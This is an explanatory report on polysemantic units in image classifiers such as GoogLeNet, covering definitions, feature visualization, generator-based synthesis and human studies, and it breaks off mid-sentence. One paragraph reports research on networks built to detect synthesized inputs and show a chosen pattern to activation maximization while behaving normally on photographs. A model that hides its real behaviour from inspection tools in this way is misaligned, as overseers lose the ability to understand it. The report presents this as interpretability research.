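The standard example of a polysemantic unit is 4e:55, which is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's 832-unit layer mixed4e. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cat faces and cat legs clearly belong together, but cats and cars don't seem to. To establish this, we need to define what it means for two things to belong together, and we need a way to rule out that the unit responds to a feature that cats and cars share.

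### What counts as a shared meaning

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models (networks that predict text), distinguishes the two by meaning. A *faceted* unit activates for several things with a shared meaning, such as the knives, forks and spoons that activate a cutlery unit, whereas a polysemantic unit activates for groups of things without one, such as dice and poetry. The researchers admit that this judgment is subjective and suggest making the definition precise in future work.

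The glossary in *Zoom In* uses these words slightly differently. It calls a feature *pure* if it responds to a single latent variable (a property of the scene behind the pixels, such as whether it contains a cat) and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. "Multifaceted" covers any feature that responds to several different cases, including polysemantic units and what Olah and colleagues call "real" multifaceted ones, such as a unit that detects a dog's head from any angle. Nguyen and colleagues also used the word broadly in 2016, without implying that a unit's facets share a meaning. In this report, as in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a unit is multifaceted only if its facets share a meaning.

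*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds a causal condition. Under its definition, a unit is polysemantic if inputs from two distinct concepts both activate it strongly, and if changing those activations alters the network's behaviour towards both concepts. This excludes a unit that responds to trucks if that response has no effect on anything later in the network. However, the formal definition requires only that the concepts are distinct, so read literally it would make the "bell pepper" unit polysemantic, since red and green peppers are distinct. The definition is presumably meant to cover only concepts that people see as unrelated, which the surrounding text mentions.

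None of these definitions prevents someone from inventing a shared meaning. For example, someone could say that a unit that responds to cats and cars is responding to physical objects. Testing the unit on other things the proposed meaning includes makes the judgement less arbitrary. A unit that responds to physical objects should also respond to chairs, and a cutlery unit should respond to a ladle, even if no ladle was among the images that suggested the name. These responses can be measured, but someone still has to decide how many exceptions to allow.

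### How the word came into use

The phenomenon had no settled name at first. Nguyen and colleagues wrote of multifaceted units and mixtures of concepts. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described units "that represent strange mixtures of ideas", with 4e:55 as the example. Black and colleagues credit that article with helping to popularize the idea. In 2020, *Zoom In* used "polysemantic neurons" as a technical term with a glossary entry. Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a talk in 2019.

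The term "polysemantic" comes from linguistics, where a polysemous word has several meanings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* credits a 2018 paper on such words, by Arora and colleagues, with first observing superposition, which is now the most common explanation for polysemantic units.

### The definitions applied to four cases

| Unit or cell | What excites it | What these things share | Description |
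|---|---|---|---|
| "bell pepper" class unit in CaffeNet | peppers of several colours, whole or cut open | the label | multifaceted |
| "something underwater" unit in CaffeNet's fc6 | turtles, divers and sharks, perhaps also bells and trucks | a setting, or perhaps round outlines | undecided |
| "Halle Berry" cell in a human brain | photographs of the actress and her printed name | one person | multifaceted |
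| 4e:55 in GoogLeNet | cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars | nothing obvious | probably polysemantic |

The label is enough to determine whether the "bell pepper" unit is polysemantic or has several facets. Applying the definitions to the "something underwater" unit requires first knowing what it responds to in the images of turtles and trucks.

The "Halle Berry" cell responded to both photographs of her face and her printed name, which shows that inputs can share a meaning without looking alike. Nguyen and colleagues cite this cell as multifaceted, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* cites a cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston as "monosemantic". Both examples come from recordings that Quian Quiroga and colleagues published in 2005. A cell can fit both descriptions, because "multifaceted" refers to how varied its inputs are and "monosemantic" to how many concepts they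 represent.

Unit 4e:55 also fits both categories. It responds to cat faces and cat legs, which are two facets of one concept, and it is polysemantic only because it also responds to cars.

### Cats, foxes and cars from one channel

The cars appeared because of a change to activation maximization. *Feature Visualization* describes the 2016 approach of starting from different kinds of image as having had limited success. It instead uses a *diversity term*, which penalizes resemblance between images optimized together. This term also showed that one unit responded to dog fur rather than to the tops of dogs' heads.

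The term compares images by their *Gram matrices*. For one image and one layer, the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) × aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. An entry on the diagonal, where i and j are the same channel, measures how active that channel is overall. An entry off the diagonal is large if two channels tend to be active in the same places. The idea comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another.

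For a set of images, the diversity term is

C = − Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ| |G_b|)

where a and b are images in the set, and each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists. It is 1 if their entries have the same proportions and 0 if no entry is non-zero in both. The search maximizes the activations and C together.

The next table applies this to four invented images, using a layer with only two channels, "fur" and "metal", and three positions.

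| Image | Fur | Metal | Entries of the Gram matrix | Similarity to image A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 8, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 8, 2, 2, 1 | 0.94 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 8 | 0.25 |

Image B has the same contents as image A in different places, and the diversity term treats the two as identical. Image C differs slightly from A because some of its fur and metal overlap. Image D differs a lot because it is mostly metal. The search therefore has to change the textures or parts in the picture to satisfy the diversity term, rather than just move a cat's face to another corner.

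For most of the units in the article, the resulting images still had something in common. A unit in mixed5a produced several kinds of ball, which makes it a good example of a multifaceted unit. But the images didn't separate the kinds cleanly, and the researchers note that one might have wanted footballs to appear apart from golf balls and tennis balls. They also say they don't yet understand the benefits of different forms of the term very well.

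For 4e:55, the set contained cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that single units are not necessarily the right things to interpret. Three years later, *Zoom In* used the same unit to introduce polysemantic neurons, but listed cat legs instead of foxes. The change shows that the list of a unit's meanings depends on who compiles it, but it doesn't affect the main claim, because foxes, cat faces and cat legs are all furry animals or parts of them.

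### Three premises behind the claim

The case for calling 4e:55 polysemantic has three premises:

- The unit responds strongly to cats and to cars.
- Cats and cars share no concept that would explain both responses.
- No simpler visual cue, such as a shape or a texture, explains both responses.

The same argument works for any unit and any two groups of images, and for some units it fails at one of these steps.

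### Whether both responses are strong

As with the trucks in fc6, a group of images doesn't by itself establish a strong response.

Images made with a diversity term have their own version of this problem. Suppose the search has four pictures of cats, each with an activation of 10, and every pairwise similarity is 1. The sum in C counts each pair twice, so C is −12. If one picture turns into a car with a similarity of 0.3 to the others, C rises by 4.2 to −7.8. With a weight of 1 on C, the search will accept the car even if its activation is only 6. A car in the set therefore doesn't have to excite the unit as much as a cat does.

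Olah and colleagues argue that a synthesized image is causal evidence, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation. That is roughly true of an ordinary search, but not when the search includes a diversity term.

In principle, a researcher can simply compare the unit's activation for real photographs of cars with its activation for photographs of cats. *Feature Visualization* shows real images for 4e:55 next to the synthesized ones, which is better evidence than the synthesized images alone, but it doesn't report how the unit's responses to cars and cats compare.

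Language models provide cases where strong responses to several things are easier to establish. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a search for units that detect two-word phrases such as "prime factors". Many units separated their phrase almost perfectly from similar ones, but on much more text, these units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one of the units examined, the strongest responses alone would not have revealed this, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion pieces of text were to the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

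The causal condition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires another experiment, which is to change the unit's activation and observe the effect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* includes such a test for a unit that responds to French. Setting the unit to zero raised a small model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In a model about a hundred times larger, the same kind of change raised the error by only 0.2%. For 4e:55, the equivalent test would be to set the unit to zero and check whether the scores for both cats and cars change. A small effect would be hard to interpret, because other units may carry much of the same information.

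### Concepts that people have no word for

Even if both responses are strong, cats and cars might share a concept that people don't recognize. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might find a unit that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix. They could call it polysemantic, although both changes increase entropy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for concepts without a natural human description, and notes that most research focuses on those people readily understand.

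Some responses that look mixed turn out to have more in common. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for a unit that responds to the titles of scientific papers. The unit it found did well on the test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text, and the rest were section headings. Another unit seemed to respond to the names of hockey players but was better described as a unit for Canada. Someone who had looked at only a few examples might have called either unit polysemantic.

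So we shouldn't conclude that two things are unrelated just because we can't think of a connection. But the possibility of an unknown concept isn't enough to rule out polysemanticity, because it exists for every unit. If a concept needs no description, whatever excites 4e:55 could count as one concept, and no unit would ever be polysemantic. A hidden concept is a serious alternative to polysemanticity only if it predicts something, such as strong responses to images that are neither cats nor cars. The Canada unit passes this test because it responds to Canadian things that have nothing to do with hockey.

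A researcher could look for such images without knowing the concept in advance. If the images that excite 4e:55 included many that seemed to lie between cats and cars, that would suggest a single unfamiliar concept. If they formed two groups with nothing in between, two concepts would be more likely. This test isn't conclusive either, because photographs of Halle Berry and her printed name would also form two groups, though both represent one concept.

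### A visual cue in both kinds of image

A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round, shiny things side by side, with some horizontal lines below. The simplest rival explanation is that 4e:55 responds to that arrangement, which would make it a pure unit with a misleading set of examples.

Olah and colleagues reject this explanation. They write that the synthesized images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The legs support this argument best, because they don't look like a face or a car, and any common cue would have to explain them too. But the cue might explain only the faces and the cars, while the unit responds to the legs because of their fur. The unit would then still respond to two different things, fur and a certain arrangement of shapes, rather than to cats and cars.

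The images themselves are weaker evidence than this argument suggests, because whiskers might appear in them only because they strengthen the arrangement of shapes.

Artificial test images would help more. *Zoom In* describes using them to test a family of units in the earlier layer mixed3b that seem to detect curves. The researchers drew curves that varied in orientation, curvature and background. Each unit responded only to curves near its own orientation, and none responded strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. A similar test for 4e:55 would use two bright discs above some horizontal lines, just as a plain circle was suggested for the "something underwater" unit. A weak response would be good evidence against this cue, but would not rule out every other cue.

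To show that a unit is monosemantic, researchers have to rule out every other thing it might respond to, including very rare ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls this extremely difficult. Two examples of different things that activate a unit are enough to show it is polysemantic only if no shared cue explains both responses. Researchers can't rule out every such cue, but they can make the argument more convincing by testing the plausible ones.

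### What the connections can show

A network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on which images someone chooses. Suppose an earlier layer has units for eyes, whiskers, windscreens, bumpers and round shapes, each with an activation of 0 or 1. A *parts unit* could calculate

ReLU(eyes + whiskers + windscreen + bumper − 0.5)

while a *round-shape unit* calculates

ReLU(2 × round shapes − 0.5)

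| Image | Parts unit | Round-shape unit |
|---|---|---|
| cat's face | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| front of a car | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| plain disc | 0 | 1.5 |
| cat's face with the eyes covered | 0.5 | 0 |

Photographs of cats and cars can't distinguish the two units, but their incoming weights are completely different. The weights can also help in choosing which altered images to test.

Olah and colleagues examined the incoming weights of the curve units and found positive weights from simpler curve units in the previous layers, arranged along the shape of the curve. They saw no sign of a second cause, although there were many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. They also set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. For 4e:55, *Zoom In* relies on the images and contains no such analysis.

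The essay does describe weights that connect cars with animals elsewhere in GoogLeNet. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car unit. Instead, the car unit's output goes to several units that seem to detect mainly dogs. This is better evidence than the images of 4e:55 that one unit can respond to unrelated things, because the signal comes from a unit that already represents cars and is unlikely to represent a visual cue that dogs also have.

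However, incoming weights can't establish that two responses are unrelated. GoogLeNet processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways, which inhibit each other over several layers. A later unit then responds to both. Its incoming weights correctly show two separate causes, even though both are dog heads. The weights can rule out a common visual cue, but someone still has to judge whether the causes share a meaning.

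Outgoing weights help with that judgement by showing what later layers use the response for. The curve units mostly feed units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes, which supports describing them as curve detectors. If 4e:55 fed only animal units, its response to cars would probably be an accident, whereas if it fed both cat and car units, the network would be using both responses. But a detector of round shapes might also feed both, because round shapes are evidence for cats and for cars. The incoming and outgoing weights are therefore much more informative together.

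The method also becomes harder to use when the connected units are polysemantic, which is when it is most needed. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The curve units were easier to study because the units before them were already well understood.

### Superposition and other explanations

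Even if 4e:55 responds to cats and cars for unrelated reasons, that doesn't explain why training produced such a unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes polysemanticity, a local property that researchers can demonstrate by studying one unit, from superposition, a global property that they can demonstrate only by finding more features in a layer than the layer has units.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. A layer with 832 units has at most 832 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are almost perpendicular. If it represents 2,000 features, some units must take part in several of them. The features then interfere with each other, so a strong "car" signal also looks slightly like a few other features.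 This does little harm if the features rarely occur together, as with cats and cars, and later layers can use other units to distinguish them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, for example, three units each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

The same kind of unit can appear when there are enough units for every feature. Suppose a layer has two units and only needs to represent whether an image contains a cat (c) and whether it contains a car (k), each 0 or 1. Training might produce

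U = ReLU(c + k) and V = ReLU(c − k)

Unit U responds to both cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. The next layer can still get "cat" from V and "car" from U − V.

| Image | U | V | Reading for cat (V) | Reading for car (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reading is wrong only when a cat and a car appear together. If that happens in one image out of 10,000, there is very little training pressure to replace U and V with a cat unit and a car unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, which found that polysemantic units can arise even when there are no more features than units.

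A unit may also calculate an intermediate quantity that is useful but unfamiliar. One way to multiply two numbers x and y is

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

For 6 and 4, this gives (100 − 4)/4 = 24. A network that uses this method needs a unit that responds to x + y, which becomes active when either number is large. Someone who varied one number at a time might conclude that the unit had two unrelated meanings, when its single meaning is the sum. This is a simple mathematical example of the earlier problem of an unrecognized concept. Such an explanation is less convincing for cats and cars, where no comparable quantity comes to mind.

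Features may also not be directions at all. Black and colleagues took GoogLeNet's activations for a photograph of a cougar and multiplied them all by the same number, which changed their strength but not their direction. The network then began to label the image as a cheetah. The meaning of a set of activations can therefore depend on both strength and direction, and someone who looks only for directions may mistake a more complicated pattern for a mixture. However, the experiment pushed the activations outside their usual range, and the researchers still find that many directions have a consistent meaning.

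In the most extreme alternative, the layer has no features that a person would recognize. A network could memorize its training images by giving each kind an arbitrary code, such as 101 for cats, 110 for cars and 011 for boats. The first unit would then be on for cats and cars, and would mean only that the code's first digit is 1. Mathematicians use similar constructions to prove what networks of a given size can represent, but these often need weights far more precise than ordinary training produces. Unit 4e:55 is unlikely to work this way.

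These explanations call for different remedies. If a layer has enough units but mixes its features, a suitable rotation of the layer can give each feature its own axis. With superposition, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes. Methods that assume a small number of features might therefore work in the first case and fail in the second.

The car unit in mixed4c is the most direct evidence on this question in GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues see it as a sign that polysemantic units are in some sense deliberate, because the network had a pure car unit and then mixed its output with dog features. This makes it unlikely that the network failed to separate cars from dogs. But a layer with enough units to represent each feature separately could mix them in the same way, so showing superposition also requires counting the features in the whole layer.

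## Whether synthesized images add anything to grouped real images

By its fourth step, the 2016 method has sorted real photographs into groups, before synthesizing any images. The photographs are clearer than the synthesized images, but Nguyen and colleagues argued that sorting them doesn't reveal what a unit has learned about a class. A photograph contains everything that was in front of the camera, and perhaps only a small part of that affects the unit.

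### A lawn mower on grass

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give an example in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the grass matters. But if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. A search that starts from noise should add grass only if grass raises the activation.

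This argument is weaker for the 2016 algorithm, which starts its search from the mean image of a group. If the mowers in a group all stand on grass, the mean image is partly green, and the search could leave that green in place, like the blue sky behind the ostriches. Starting this way makes it easier to get a picture of the group, but it loses part of the main advantage of synthesis.

The choice of regularizer involves a similar trade-off. *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the picture. Using no constraint gives static. At the other end, picking images from the dataset brings back the accidental link between mowers and grass. Generators and other models that have learned what photographs look like sit close to the dataset end. They give the most realistic synthesized pictures, but they make it unclear what comes from the unit and what comes from the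 learned prior.

### Optimizing the input of a generator

The 2016 generator paper takes this approach. Its search changes the input of a second network, the generator, which draws the image:

y* = argmax [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here y is a code of 4,096 numbers, G(y) is the image the generator produces from it, a is the unit's activation, and ‖y‖ is the norm of y. The weight λ is 0.005.

The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their fc6 codes. Training rewarded images that were close to the original photograph, produced similar activations in a comparison network, and could not be distinguished from real photographs by another network. The generator stays fixed during the search. Each step backpropagates the derivative of the activation through the image and the generator to the code, and every number in the code is kept within a range typical of real images.

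Nguyen and colleagues get several images for a unit by starting from several random codes, without grouping photographs or averaging them. Real images influence the result only through the generator, which was trained on all of ImageNet.

One test of how much of the result comes from the generator used three new classifiers, each trained on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet images and the other half contained altered versions. One classifier's altered images had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The same generator, used for all the class units, produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered classes.

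This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force a normal layout and normal colours on every unit. It is weaker evidence about the grass, because a generator trained on images that mostly show mowers on lawns might add a lawn to any mower. To test that, someone could train a classifier on mowers photographed only in car parks and check whether grass still appears in the pictures generated for its "lawn mower" unit.

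The generator also worked well for a classifier of the same design trained on scenes instead of objects. In that network, people who looked at real images had linked unit 106 of the fifth layer to TV screens, and the synthesized images showed that the unit also responded to people on TV. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, whose design differs even more from CaffeNet's. A poor picture may therefore mean only that the generator suits the network poorly. Even for CaffeNet, the method produced poor images of human and animal faces.

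In the scene network, pictures for units in fc6 and fc7 seemed to blend different objects, as they had in CaffeNet. So the mixtures do not depend on the 2016 starting images or the ImageNet labels, but they could still depend on the network's design, which was nearly the same in both.

### Types of image that the search leaves out

For some classes, the generator didn't produce a standard view of the object, such as a whole school bus or a dog standing on four legs. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that such views were too rare in the training data, so they counted them for ten classes.

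| Class | Share of training images with a standard view | Synthesized images often show it |
|---|---|---|
| school bus | 2% | no |
| tabby cat | 3% | no |
| Irish terrier | 4% | no |
| hartebeest | 6% | no |
| cup | 18% | no |
| joystick | 19% | yes |
| lipstick | 29% | yes |
| table lamp | 31% | yes |
| beacon | 39% | yes |
| brambling (a finch) | 49% | yes |

They then moved the standard views of the first five classes into five new classes, enlarged each class to about 1,300 images by adding altered copies, and trained a classifier on the resulting 1,005 classes. For the new class units, the generator produced a whole bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet.

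The generator could evidently draw a whole bus, so a limit on what it could produce doesn't explain why whole buses were missing from the earlier pictures. Their absence also doesn't show that the original "school bus" unit ignored whole buses, since it might have responded to them strongly while the search kept ending at more common views. With about 1,300 training images, 2% is 26 photographs, which a person sorting the real images could find, so the photographs are better here for seeing all the types.

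The same paper describes a way to get more varied images by exciting two class units at once. Maximizing the sum of their activations often produces an image for whichever unit is easier to excite, so the experimenters also penalize the difference between the two activations. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced an image of people eating a lobster from a plate, and combining "prison" with "candles" produced the outside of a prison at night. Nguyen and colleagues regard these as new facets of one of the units. However, the darkness around the prison might be due only to the "candles" unit. One could check this by brightening the scene and measuring the "prison" unit on its own.

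### Sampling varied images

The deep generator's pictures tend to resemble the nine photographs that activate a unit most. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the generated pictures were nearly always close-ups against a green background, while randomly chosen cardoon photographs were more varied.

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for one best image with a process that keeps moving from one good image to another. Each step changes the code h as follows:

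new h = h + ε₁(E(G(h)) − h) + ε₂ × ∂log p/∂h + noise

The first term uses the generator G and an encoder E, which is AlexNet up to fc6. The generator produces an image from the code h, and the encoder turns that image back into a code. If h is unlike the code of any real image, the new code should be more realistic, and the step moves h slightly towards it. The second term raises p, the probability of the chosen class. The third adds random noise.

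In the version with the best pictures, the weight on the learned prior (ε₁) is 0.00001, the weight on the class unit (ε₂) is 1, and the noise is practically zero, so the noise cannot explain much of the variety. Without the prior term, the process stayed at nearly the same image for many steps. When ε₁ was too large, it moved through generic images that no longer belonged to the class. The prior therefore makes the process move between types of image, while the class unit keeps it within the class.

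The researchers also applied the method to hidden units. For a conv5 unit that responds to text, they ran the process from 10 starting points for 200 steps each, which gave 2,000 images. They discarded images in which the unit did not clearly dominate the other channels at the same position (a softmax value below 0.97), then arranged 400 of the rest on a t-SNE map. This reverses the order of the 2016 procedure, since the images are synthesized first and then arranged by similarity.

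Synthesized images for unit 196 in conv5, which earlier work had called a face detector, showed human faces, dog faces and masks. They also showed houses whose windows looked like eye sockets, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The houses are a good example of what synthesis can contribute, because they suggest a specific mistake the unit might make. Anyone can test this by collecting photographs of such houses and measuring the unit's activation. Until someone does, the windows might be an artifact of the generator that happens to activate the unit.

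Even with this method, real photographs are more varied than the synthesized images. Nguyen and colleagues scored the similarity of images within each class, with lower scores for more varied images. The score averaged 0.23 for synthesized images and 0.10 for real ones. When they used a captioning network to guide the generator, it did poorly on people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set. A type of image missing from the generator's training data can therefore be missing from the results, much as it would be from a set of grouped photographs.

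### Steering the search towards a chosen type

In their 2021 article *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues let the experimenter choose the type of image. They studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Like the "Halle Berry" cell, some of its units respond to both photographs of a person and that person's printed name.

To steer the search towards text, for example, they collect images of text and train a simple linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images by their activations in an earlier layer. This gives a list of weights w, one for each activation in that layer. The search then maximizes

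f(g) + w · (g ⊙ ∂f/∂g)

where g is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f(g) is the activation of the unit under study, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose the earlier layer has only two channels, "eyes" and "letters", both with an activation of 2 (the numbers are invented). To ask for text, the experimenter gives eyes a weight of 0 and letters a weight of 1. If letters have no effect on the unit, ∂f/∂g might be 1 for eyes and 0 for letters. The second term is then 0 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 0 = 0, so adding letters doesn't increase it. If letters do raise the unit's activation, with a derivative of 1, the second term is 2. The requested content therefore increases the term only if it also raises the unit's activation.

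This separates the two contributions more clearly than a generator does, because the experimenter's contribution is a known list of weights. But the method can only show types that someone has thought to collect images for. It also rewards text whenever the unit's response to letters is above zero, so a convincing picture of text doesn't show that the unit responds to text as strongly as to faces. Grouped top-activating images could help with both problems by suggesting the types and providing real activations to compare.

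### Predicting a unit's response from its images

People mostly judge synthesized images by eye. A stricter test is whether the images help people predict how a unit will respond to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two such experiments on GoogLeNet, with 10 and 23 participants.

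In the main version, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine at the opposite extreme. These reference images were either synthesized or real. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later designed a harder task for the same network. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square 90 pixels wide covering a different part. In one version the square was where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other it was where it lowered the activation least. Participants saw both versions and chose the one with the higher activation.

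| Experiment | Synthesized references | Real references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing a photograph, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| choosing a photograph, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested in this form |
| choosing a photograph, one reference image | about 65% | 73% | not tested in this form |
| choosing between covered photographs | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

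In the first task, participants did clearly better with real images than with synthesized ones. They were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing units that looked especially interpretable made no significant difference.

One objection is that real references have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but less convincing if the aim is to separate the mower from the grass, because someone can correctly match a new photograph to the references by the grass alone.

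The second task addresses this objection. A person who thinks the unit responds to grass will predict the wrong result when the square covers the mower. If synthesized images isolate the cause of a response, they should help most on this task. They helped compared with having no references, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant advantage over real images.

The result is fairly reliable for an average unit. The study had 323 online participants and two experts, both from the research team, whose results followed the same pattern. It also tested five real images together with four synthesized ones, and real images with everything blurred except the most important patch, but neither did noticeably better. All the scores were low, and participants without any references already reached 60%, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a modest advantage.

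A larger study followed in 2023. It again used nine reference images from each extreme and cost about $12,000, according to Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They write that synthesized images scored consistently lower than real ones in all three studies. In the 2021 study, this fits only a side experiment that repeated the original task online, because scores in the main task were almost equal.

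### Units with several types of image

Borowski and colleagues (2020) chose some units at random and others because they looked easy to interpret, while Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) sampled units at random from nine layers. Neither study specifically selected units that respond to several types of image. Some of the units may have been polysemantic, but the results don't separate them from the rest.

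Weak evidence suggests that such units would be harder. Borowski and colleagues looked at the units on which people did badly and found that their reference images often seemed diverse or gave conflicting information about what mattered. This was an informal observation, and the difficult units also included some with no recognizable feature.

The missing comparison matters because an average score can hide poor performance on one type of image. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and flowers, and 70% of the test photographs that activate it show dogs (the numbers here are invented). A participant who has seen only dogs among the references might be right 92% of the time on dogs and 50% on flowers. The overall score would be 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 79%, which looks like decent understanding of the unit even though the participant doesn't know that it responds to flowers.

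A unit can also score high even though it responds to more than one thing. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that chooses whichever new photograph is most similar to any one of the nine references. If eight references show dogs and one shows a flower, the program can still correctly choose a new photograph of either. But the program is an imperfect substitute for people. Its agreement with their choices reached at most 0.71, in early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

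A direct test of the 2016 idea would use units whose top images fall into clearly different groups. Some participants would see a few real images from each group, others would see one synthesized image per group, and others would see both. The test photographs would come equally from all the groups, and the experimenters would report a score for each group. If the test also included the covered squares, it would show whether synthesized images help people find the relevant part of an image once the grouping has shown them the types. The published results make a large benefit seem unlikely, but they don't rule one out.

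### Whether synthesized images reflect normal behaviour

These experiments measure how much people learn from the images. Geirhos and colleagues raise a separate problem: a unit may respond to synthesized images for different reasons than to photographs. They built networks that exploit this difference by adding a circuit that detects whether the input looks synthesized. If it does, the circuit makes the unit respond to a pattern they chose. The unit's responses to photographs stay practically the same, but activation maximization produces a picture unrelated to its normal behaviour.

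Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a deliberate trick. But Geirhos and colleagues found that an unmodified GoogLeNet processes synthesized images quite differently from photographs through much of the network. This may help explain why the synthesized references were less useful in the first prediction task. More realistic pictures might reduce the difference, but they would depend more on the prior. None of the human experiments above tested the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, which doesn't rely on the extremes.

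Editing real photographs would test more directly whether the "lawn mower" unit uses the grass, as it would for the ostriches and their sky. An experimenter who replaced the grass with gravel should also try other replacements, because the gravel itself might lower the activation.

Generators could be useful for this kind of editing. Nguyen and colleagues removed a square 100 pixels wide from photographs and used their method to fill the gap with content for a chosen class, such as "bell pepper". The new content usually made sense but didn't always match its surroundings. Visible edges could also affect the activation, so the experimenter would need to fill some gaps with new grass as a comparison. The rest of each photograph would still be real, which limits how much of the result could come from the prior.

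## How later work groups a unit's top images and counts its concepts

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues set the number of image groups by hand and used the groups only to get starting points for synthesis. Later researchers use the groups to estimate how many concepts a unit responds to, and some then split the unit into one part per group. The results depend heavily on how they measure the similarity of two images and how they choose the number of groups.

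### Grouping images by their activations

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, followed the 2016 procedure fairly closely. They studied a 2,048-channel layer near the output of Inception V3, a convolutional classifier. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most from a reduced ImageNet with 130 photographs per class. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions, which gave every image a code of 2,048 numbers.

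Agglomerative clustering then determined the number of groups. It starts with every image as its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within a set distance, here 15. K-means sorted the images into that many groups, and the researchers removed outliers and any group with fewer than five images.

Unit 35 responded to apples, sports and net-like patterns. Only three images showed nets, so that group was below the minimum size and was removed. The cleaning kept 52 of the 100 images. It makes the groups purer, but it also removes the rare types that someone might most want to find.

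For each remaining group, the researchers averaged the codes and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction. The images that ranked highest along one direction showed apples, and those along the other showed sports. Activation maximization also gave clearer pictures for the directions than for the unit. The apple direction produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem. The sports direction produced large green areas resembling playing fields, so "sports" may be too broad a description.

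Eight people judged the images for directions from the first eight units. They always identified the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. However, the average code of almost any set of apple photographs would probably rank other apples highly, whether or not unit 35 responds to them. The test shows that the layer can represent apples separately from sports, but it gives little evidence about why this unit responds to apples.

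Two other units show how the distance threshold affects the number of groups. Unit 16 responded to elliptical objects of many kinds, and its images formed a single group. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, which formed two groups, one of scuba divers and one of general scenes such as coral. The two groups merged at a higher threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues don't regard divers and coral as entirely different concepts, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously. Unit 1 is multifaceted at either threshold by the definitions used here, so the number of groups is not a count of unrelated concepts.

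### Grouping images by what caused the response

A layer code records everything the network detects in an image, including things that have no effect on the unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of unit 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images also contain things such as airplanes or boats, which make their codes differ. Grouping by activations could therefore separate the images with airplanes from those with boats, although the unit responds to neither.

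They compare images by what contributed to the unit's activation. For each unit i in the layer below, they calculate

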